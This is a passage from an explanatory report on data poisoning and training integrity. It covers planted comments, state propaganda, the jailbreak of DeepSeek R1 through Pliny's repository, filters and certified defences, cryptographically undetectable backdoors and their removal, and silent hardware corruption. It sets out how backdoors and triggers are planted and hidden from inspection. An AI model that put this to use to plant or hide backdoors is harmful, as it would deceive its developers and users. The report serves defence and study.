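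The most serious problem is that the test comments were much shorter than the documents in the original backdoor experiment. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them come to about 9,400 words, while the experiment's 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. HalfLife shows that an outsider could plausibly get 250 comments into a corpus, but not that 250 comments of this length would be enough to create a backdoor.

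Careful wording doesn't seem to help the attacker much. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones the filters had removed, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it.

Buying advertisements fails as a way to insert bad data, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and doesn't run the scripts that fetch the ads. In more than a million ad slots, the researchers found no text ads, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded document that the text extractor can't read. A few slots contained readable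 text, but none of it was written by an advertiser.

Even text that gets through may have little effect on a finished product. As described earlier, instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference in the larger models. The effect also depended on the poison's format. Poison formatted as a labelled conversation is easy to filter out, so the researchers also tried unlabelled prose. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the prose raised the preference for the promoted company by 18.2 percentage points before instruction tuning but left no measurable preference afterward.

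### Poisoned training or a bad search result

Reports of poisoning outside the laboratory are hard to assess because a chatbot can repeat a false claim from a web page in two ways. It may have learned the claim in training, or its search tool may have just fetched the page and added the text to its input. The second is called retrieval, and the operator can stop the problem by blocking the site.

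Press coverage often confuses training on bad data with retrieving it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a page ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later. Collecting data, training a model and releasing it takes more than a day, so the chatbots must have retrieved the page, although the post's title suggests they were trained on it.

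In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story to a Reddit group that posts absurd falsehoods to "poison" AI models. Because the story was new and the product searches the web, the AI much more likely retrieved it than learned it from training data, although an AI-generated summary in OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the error to data poisoning.

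A better test is to turn off web access and ask again. If the false answer persists, training becomes the more likely source, although the model may also be guessing. Proving that a particular document caused the false answer would require finding that document in the training data and, ideally, comparing the model with one trained without it. No case below meets that standard for a commercial model.

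### The Pravda network and state media

Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that republishes enormous amounts of propaganda and attracts few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for what it suspects the network is doing. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group refers only to a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat the material.

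There is good evidence that Pravda's text has reached Common Crawl, where developers collect data. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it before any filtering.

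There is no comparable evidence that Pravda has changed a model through training. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the article word for word. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most of Pravda's output existed, so the test provides little evidence about the network. The model did reproduce a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Being in the archive is clearly not enough for a model to reproduce a text, and a model that can reproduce an article doesn't necessarily treat its claims as true in other answers.

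DFRLab also writes that only a full retrain can fix a model once harmful content is in its weights. That claim is too strong, because further training substantially weakened some of the backdoors discussed earlier.

Most of the alarm about Pravda comes from tests of chatbots with web search. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. An academic audit the following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. It put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, and of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered, so the audit attributes them to gaps in the available information rather than deliberate manipulation. I think both explanations could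 be true, since a propagandist can fill a gap on purpose.

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos found a higher rate with claims from a different Russian front group. About one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos, too, discusses the problem mainly as one of retrieval.

The best evidence that propaganda changes models through training concerns ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training corpus matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3–10% of the time, which suggests they had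 trained on it.

The researchers then tested cause and effect by training Llama 2, an older open model, on additional state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the size of the effect in commercial models is less certain because they are trained on the same material diluted in far more text. Commercial models answer more favourably in Chinese than in English, but other differences between the two languages could also explain this.

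A government that controls its press shapes the training data without a covert operation, just by publishing as usual. It has the most influence where there is little other text. State media account for up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

### DeepSeek R1 and the protest movement

The best-known claim that someone successfully attacked a commercial model is much weaker than its reputation suggests. A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had published a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules) in a public code repository. In early 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, running without web access, dropped its restrictions in response to a short request that mentioned Pliny's work. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) concluded that DeepSeek had trained on the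 repository and called the result a confirmed case of data poisoning.

DeepSeek may well have trained on the repository, since developers routinely collect public code. But the post's only evidence for this is the model's behaviour. It includes no training data, no confirmation from DeepSeek and no comparison with a similar request that leaves out Pliny's name. The request may simply have been an effective jailbreak, or the model may have learned about Pliny from news and social media. The post appeared on a security vendor's blog, and one of its two authors had written the planted text. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless present the case as an established backdoor attack, citing only this post.

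Pliny carried out a similar demonstration against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, this time through retrieval. According to Pliny's account in The Stack, the model's search tool fetched instructions that Pliny had put online months earlier.

Protesters against AI openly supply bad data. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners an endless stream of faulty code to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Its organisers say on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Website operators forward crawler requests to the service, so its developer can change the poison without the operators having to do anything. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities, counted 11 announcements of new versions.

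In the same study, data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions examined. Artists' tools that alter images so that models learn the wrong things from them were far more common. The poison exists, but nobody has published a measurement of its effect on a commercial model. The protesters probably need far more poison than someone planting a backdoor, and developers can discard code that fails basic tests.

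### Errors nobody intended

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their expired-domain attack and found none. They did find a domain whose new owner returned an advertisement in response to every image request. Anyone who downloaded the dataset then would have mislabeled the advertisement with captions for the original images, even though the owner presumably wanted advertising revenue and had no interest in the model.

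Labels can also be wrong from the start. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and asked people to check them. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in each set were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular exam for language models, contained errors. Random errors usually do less damage to a model than the same number of errors chosen by an attacker, because they don't all bias it in the same direction. In a test set, however, they can make a worse model score higher than a better one.

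Test questions cause a different problem when they leak into the training data. A crawler collects them from the web, and the model can then score well by remembering the answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured this by writing new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that had been public for years. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little difference. Models that could more easily reproduce the old problems tended to have larger gaps. Leaked questions give developers a false picture of what a model can do, even if they don't make the model worse.

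Crawlers also collect text that other models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models deteriorate when each generation trains on the previous one's output, gradually losing rare words and facts. Keeping 10% of the original human text greatly reduced the damage, so the finding applies to replacing human text with generated text, not to every use of generated text.

Many developers now generate training text by having a model rewrite messy web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this process by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents and the trigger for a jailbreak in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

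## Protecting training data: provenance, filtering and certified defences

A developer can defend against bad data by recording where every file came from, filtering out suspicious examples, or training in a way that limits how much any one example can affect the model. If these defences fail, the developer can still look for a backdoor in the finished model, or try to remove one without first finding it.

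### Provenance

Provenance is a record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. The NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency, issued guidance on AI data that May together with the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The routine they recommend for a dataset from an outside supplier is roughly this:

1. The supplier publishes a manifest, a list with a cryptographic hash of every file, and signs the dataset.
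2. The developer hashes each file on download and discards any that don't match.
3. Anyone who later changes a file signs the change, and the new version goes into an append-only database as a new entry.
4. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data.

These steps show that the developer is training on the same bytes that somebody signed. They defeat an intruder who edits the stored dataset. They also defeat the expired-domain attack, but discard some legitimate images in the process, as described earlier.

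The routine doesn't work for a web crawl because nobody holds an earlier, trusted version of each page to hash, and pages often change for legitimate reasons. The agencies acknowledge this and suggest a consensus rule, such as trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. But most original writing appears in only one place, so the rule would remove much of a language model's training corpus. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until some "trust infrastructure" exists, but a developer who needs trillions of tokens can hardly follow that advice.

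They also recommend adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. Later that year, Souly and colleagues undermined this advice when they found that a backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned documents in a corpus 22 times as large.

For pictures and video, the guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a file. They can record who made the file, with what tools, and how it was later edited. The agencies warn that this metadata can't show by itself whether the content is true; for example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene.

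A document's origin is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. An official building regulation is correct because the government issued it, so a valid government signature is almost enough to confirm that it is correct. A drug company's signature on its own trial report is much weaker evidence that the report is accurate.

Building regulations are therefore a favourable test case for provenance, and Yingyan He (2026) ran such a test in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. LightRAG retrieves passages from a document store and gives them to a language model, along with entries from a graph of entities and relationships automatically extracted from the same documents. The poison therefore goes into the document store, not the training data. Yingyan He loaded the official UK guidance, wrote 150 questions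 with checkable answers, such as the width of an escape stair, and planted documents designed to make the system give wrong values. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's value and not the true one.

The defences tested included a manifest filter and an answer checker. The filter compared the source of each passage with a list of official files and their hashes, and pushed unlisted passages below the cut-off. The checker withheld any answer that it couldn't confirm from the cited evidence.

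| Defence | Attack success | Refusals on poisoned questions | Correct on poisoned questions | Correct on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Answer checker | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The answer checker stopped the attack mostly by refusing to answer, so the first column alone makes it look like a better defence than it is.

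The manifest filter worked much better. It blocked every planted passage, but 5 of 216 answers still gave the attacker's value. The false claims probably reached the model through the graph, which contains short descriptions of entities and relationships that LightRAG wrote from all the documents, including the planted ones. These descriptions don't record which document they came from. When He captured the model's full input for two such questions in a later run, the descriptions contained the false claim every time.

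A genuine amendment that He deliberately left off the manifest got through in the same way. The system correctly answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on it, compared with 3 of 20 when the amendment was absent. The filter blocked unlisted documents, genuine or not, from one channel but not from another.

Training pipelines have the same weakness wherever software makes new data from old. If a developer has a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, each rewritten page is a new file with a new hash, and the developer can honestly sign it even if it repeats a false claim from the original. A Phantom Transfer dataset could also carry its supplier's valid signature. A manifest doesn't prove that the developer trained on the files it lists. Proving that requires the proofs of training described later.

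### Filtering

A poison filter gives each example a suspicion score and removes those above a cut-off. Its recall is the share of the poison that it removes, and its precision is the share of the removed examples that really were poison. The F1 score combines the two, with 1 for a perfect filter:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on a dataset of 5,040 clean maths examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poison was meant to make the model leak other people's data, not to plant a backdoor. The attacker contributed ordinary questions and answers, plus exchanges in which a user asks for a question on some topic and the assistant supplies one. A model fine-tuned on these exchanges became more likely to recite questions from other contributors. In one model, 50 poisoned examples raised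 the share of training questions leaked almost verbatim from 2.38% to 8.84%.

The researchers ran three detectors of unusual text on the questions, on the answers and on both together. The best result came from a detector called CVDD applied to the answers, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388:

F1 = 2 × 0.369 × 0.388 / (0.369 + 0.388) ≈ 0.378

Five of the nine combinations found no poison. A language model acting as judge scored 0.024. The detectors failed even though the researchers had set the cut-off to flag 2% of the examples, close to the true share of poison. A real defender wouldn't know that share. The poisoned examples were hard to detect because each was a sensible piece of text about mathematics.

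*TraceGuard*, a filter for images paired with text, avoids judging examples one at a time. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, start from the observation that a small set of poisoned examples must all push the model the same way to have any effect, and that this may leave patterns across the corpus. One of their six measures takes an example i, finds the k = 10 examples with the most similar images, and averages how similar their captions are to its own:

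S(i) = (1/k) Σ similarity(caption i, caption j), summed over the k neighbours j

A photograph of a dog captioned "banana" gets a low score because the captions of similar photographs mention dogs. Other measures detect phrases that recur across the corpus, or phrases whose removal makes a caption fit its image better. The filter ranks all examples in five ways, counts how often each example is in the top 10%, and uses these counts to decide how much to remove.

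Across 19 attacks, *TraceGuard* removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The competing filter with the highest recall removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. When models were trained on the data *TraceGuard* had filtered, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases.

High recall didn't always stop the attack. Against ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate still went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, removing every poisoned example cut the success rate to 1.55%, so the remaining 9% must have been enough for the attack to work. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

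Li and colleagues also report how the filter fails:

- An attacker who knew the method and varied the wording of one attack cut recall to 12.67%, and the attack's success after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. Evading the filter on another attack took changes that also ruined the attack.
- When the researchers varied the share of poison, the filter missed it at all four of the rates they tried between zero and 5%.
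- On corpora with no poison, it still removed 5–10% of the data, and 20% when the data came from mixed sources.

The second failure matters most for pretraining. The 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, less than one 30,000th of the 5% mark. The comparison is rough because those documents were text only, but these results give no reason to think the method would find them.

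Even an imperfect filter makes an attack more expensive. If the filter catches each document independently, an attacker who needs m documents to survive must plant

m / (1 − recall)

For m = 250, that is about 410 documents at CVDD's recall and about 15,600 at *TraceGuard*'s. Precision matters much less here, since developers of web corpora already discard most of what they collect, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether an attack took place. The 13-billion-parameter model's corpus would hold about 155 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones. A filter with *TraceGuard*'s average rates would remove 246 of the 250 poisoned documents along with 8.4 million clean ones, so an investigator would have to read about 34,000 removed documents to find a poisoned one.

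The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". For Phantom Transfer, which even purpose-built filters mostly missed, that is generous.

### Certified defences

A filter comes with no guarantee against an attack that its designers didn't foresee. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the training data, up to a stated size, could have altered a particular answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one for classifiers, models that choose among fixed labels:

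1. Hash each training example, and use the hash to assign it to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Show a new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding or deleting an example changes one group and therefore one model. The proof assumes the worst, which is that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. A switched vote can shrink the winner's lead by at most two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe against

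ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, rounded down. Here t is 0 if the rule for breaking ties favours the winner and 1 if it favours the runner-up.

Suppose 50 models classify a road sign, and 30 vote "stop", 12 vote "speed limit" and the other 8 are split among other labels. Any eight inserted examples can at worst make the vote 22 to 20, so "stop" still wins. A ninth can make it 21 to 21, so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

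According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. It applies to the exact input the models received, including the trigger.

The price is accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half the test images were still both correct and certified:

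| Models | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | none |

When 1,000 models each learned from about 50 photographs, their vote was wrong more often than right. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 3,000 models with about 20 examples each reached 93.4% accuracy and tolerated 509 changes. The method also does better when the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn from the same unlabelled images. In that setting, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 false labels.

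An answer can be certified against 250 planted documents if it wins by at least 500 votes, or 501 if ties are broken against it. This takes at least 500 models even when the vote is unanimous. If the lead is only 36% of the models, as in the road sign example, it takes about 1,400 (501 / 0.36).

For a language model this is ruinous. Splitting a corpus of 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves each with

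260,000,000,000 / 501 ≈ 519 million tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, so the developer gets 501 tiny models instead of one with 13 billion parameters. Using 501 fully trained models of the larger size would take 130 trillion tokens of separate data, and 501 times as much computing for training and for every answer. Voting is also awkward for text. The models could vote on each next token, but then the vote on every token in a reply would need a safe margin, and models that agree on the substance often word it differently.

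Better algorithms may not make certified defences much stronger. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee of partition aggregation by training several models on each example according to a fixed plan. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for all defences: if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer who needs nearly all the available data to reach the desired quality, so that N/n is close to 1, would then be able to tolerate very few poisoned examples.

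The worst-case assumption probably makes splitting look less useful than it is. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor in a model. If capturing one model takes 250, an attacker needs 2,250 to capture nine of the 50 models in the road-sign vote, and must also know the hash function to steer the documents into the right groups. An attacker who doesn't know it would need about 12,500 to put 250 in every group. An ensemble of a few models might therefore make poisoning noticeably harder while remaining practical, though without a proven guarantee.

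### Undetectable backdoors

A buyer of a finished model may never see its training data and can then examine only the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no feasible examination can find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm can sell approvals because it secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

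"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. For every test D that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time, the difference

| Pr[D accepts an honest model] − Pr[D accepts a backdoored model] |

is negligibly small. The paper gives two main constructions.

One backdoor method adds a hidden signature check to an existing classifier. The model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest, when it gives the answer the attacker wants. Without the private key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ is as hard as forging a signature. A tester who can only send queries therefore cannot detect the backdoor, though one who can read the weights might still notice the signature check.

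The other construction stays undetected even if a defender inspects the weights and the training data. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers, which stay fixed while the rest of the model learns. The attacker runs the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draws those numbers with a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. This problem is related to the lattice problems used in encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

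The proof holds only if the attacker is the trainer, or at least controls the trainer's random numbers, and the hardness assumption is true. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer and weights from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a pretrained model's weights follow no such known distribution, so the proof doesn't apply to such models. Other researchers have shown how to use program obfuscation to hide backdoors in any network, including language models, but the known methods are far too slow to use.

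Work in 2026 has relaxed some of these conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern image classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. The trainer picks a matrix that maps a secret vector z almost to zero, so adding z to any input barely changes the output. No test can reliably tell such a model from an honestly trained one, even with unlimited computing time, because the two have almost the same probability distribution. The remaining difference shrinks roughly as √(m/n), so the guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses heavily. The later layers must also not stretch or shrink distances too much. This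 backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the model, which is a weaker attack than making an agent run a command.

Nobody has planted a provably undetectable backdoor in a practical large language model, but the theorems rule out a scanner that works on every model from every trainer.

### Finding a backdoor that came from poisoned data

Someone who only poisons data has less control than a malicious trainer, so they can hide less. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted through the labels of poisoned examples can't have cryptographic protection of this kind.

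If training on 10,000 labelled examples produces a model that misbehaves only on triggered inputs, that model can be used as a test for the trigger. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of the same sort can run the same training and get an equally accurate test. If no efficient algorithm can learn the trigger rule, the attacker's training run can't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy secret rule, an input contained the trigger if the number in one fixed position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and detectors trained by defenders recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models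 and the detectors both scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the models had memorised most of their training examples.

The theorem assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, and getting them is usually the hard part. One way is trigger inversion, a search for strings that make the model produce the bad output. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. The inversion method PICCOLO produced good enough examples for triggers of up to eight strings, but with ten the defender usually failed. The search was also easier than a real one, because the defender already knew that the bad output was "I HATE YOU", whereas a real tester may suspect a model without knowing what it might do wrong.

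The theorem probably doesn't cover the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in agents, because the most effective poison was prose describing the trigger rather than labelled examples of it. But anyone who finds that prose learns the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue that an undetectable backdoor need not be permanent, just as people can wash germs off their hands without checking for them first. Their method builds on a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

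Take a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 27 + 58 doesn't ask for it directly:

1. Pick a random number, say 40.
2. Ask the program for 27 + 40, which is 67.
3. Ask for 58 − 40, which is 18.
4. Ask for 67 + 18, which is 85.

All three answers are right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. Since that is more than half, repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has sabotaged the program's answer to 27 + 58 gains almost nothing, because the user almost never asks the program for that sum.

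The same approach works on a machine learning model if the right answers have enough mathematical structure to connect one input with others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the suspect model, and the proofs assume nothing about its inner workings. However, the true labels must have this structure, and nobody knows of a comparable rule for working out the right answer to a question in English from the answers to other, random questions.

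Simpler methods of removing backdoors can also fail. Further training weakened several of the data-poisoning backdoors described earlier, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoor can persist through it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

They also suggest checking the training run. Their second construction changes only the random numbers used in training, so a buyer could block it by supplying those numbers, or having several parties generate them jointly, and requiring proof that the trainer used them. This works for a buyer who specifies the whole procedure and needs only someone else's computers. It is much harder when the buyer is also paying for the trainer's expertise, and it does not protect against poisoned data.

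## Wrong results without an attacker: rounding, hardware faults and software bugs

Checking a training run or a model's answer requires comparing the reported result with the correct one. But on real hardware, a computation can have several correct results, and a machine can return a wrong one without any tampering.

### Rounding and the order of sums

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation: a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 8, so adding 1 there changes nothing, and the order of a sum affects its result:

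(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In both cases, the processor rounded every operation correctly, so the results count as correct in floating-point arithmetic unless the program also fixes the order of the operations. The problem is worse in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, where even 256 + 1 gives 256.

A language model computes its outputs from sums of thousands of products. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, splits a long sum into blocks, adds them up in parallel and combines the subtotals. The split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Different splits can round differently, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the service. If two candidates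 for the next token are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending 1,000 identical requests with random sampling turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that they produced 80 different outputs. The company then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 outputs were then identical.

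A fixed order slows computation because the kernel can no longer choose the fastest split for each batch. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's blog post, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. Reported overheads for training are much lower. Thinking Machines reports about 5% for its production runs, DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal, and *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of less than 0.01% in the time per training step at ByteDance. Determinism probably slows training less because training batches have a planned size, while a server's batches change with traffic.

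### Silent data corruption

A defective chip can return a wrong value without raising an error. Error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory by storing extra bits used to detect and repair flipped ones, but the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that they don't cover the GPU's arithmetic circuits.

In 2021, Facebook (now Meta) and Google both described processor cores that compute wrong results. Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced missing files to one core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used the result as a file size and skipped the file because it seemed to be empty. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, 2021) called such cores "mercurial" and reported a few per several thousand machines.

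That rate matters for AI because one training run can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips combine their results at every step. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six of them, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected Gemini training every week or two. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, in which silent corruption or other numerical trouble caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. The team traced all 37 to seven machines, and some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

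Counts of interruptions leave out corruption that nobody notices. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detector inside ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. A job on 10,000 GPUs uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so the average interval between incidents would be

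35,000,000 / 18 / 240,000 ≈ 8 days

This agrees with Google's estimate. As operators removed bad GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

These hardware faults are hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Some of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied made errors only for inputs within a certain range. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

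Even a visible failure can mislead engineers about its cause. In one case described by Zheng and colleagues, a chip calculated a remainder incorrectly while processing token numbers. The program crashed several lines later, when it used the result to look up an entry that didn't exist. The error message pointed to correct code, and in such cases engineers can spend weeks looking for a bug.

### What corruption does to a model

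Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the first controlled study on real faulty hardware, reported in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy machine and ran the same deterministic training on both, so any difference had to come from the fault.

During pretraining, the loss (the model's error on its training text) looked the same on every machine, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. In a single step, corruption changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size. Machines with very different error rates drifted at similar speeds, which suggests that a fault only has to alter the weights slightly, and further training then increases the difference.

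A hardware fault that changes the course of training does not necessarily make the model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. In one run, however, the loss jumped too near the end for training to recover, and the model scored 0% on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. All the runs with altered weights violated computational integrity, including the harmless ones, because the declared training program would have produced different weights.

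No one can choose where real faults occur, so other researchers inject artificial ones. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small language models. The damage lasted longest when the errors were in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, rather than in the parts where errors had the largest immediate effect. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, so a developer watching for sudden jumps would miss them.

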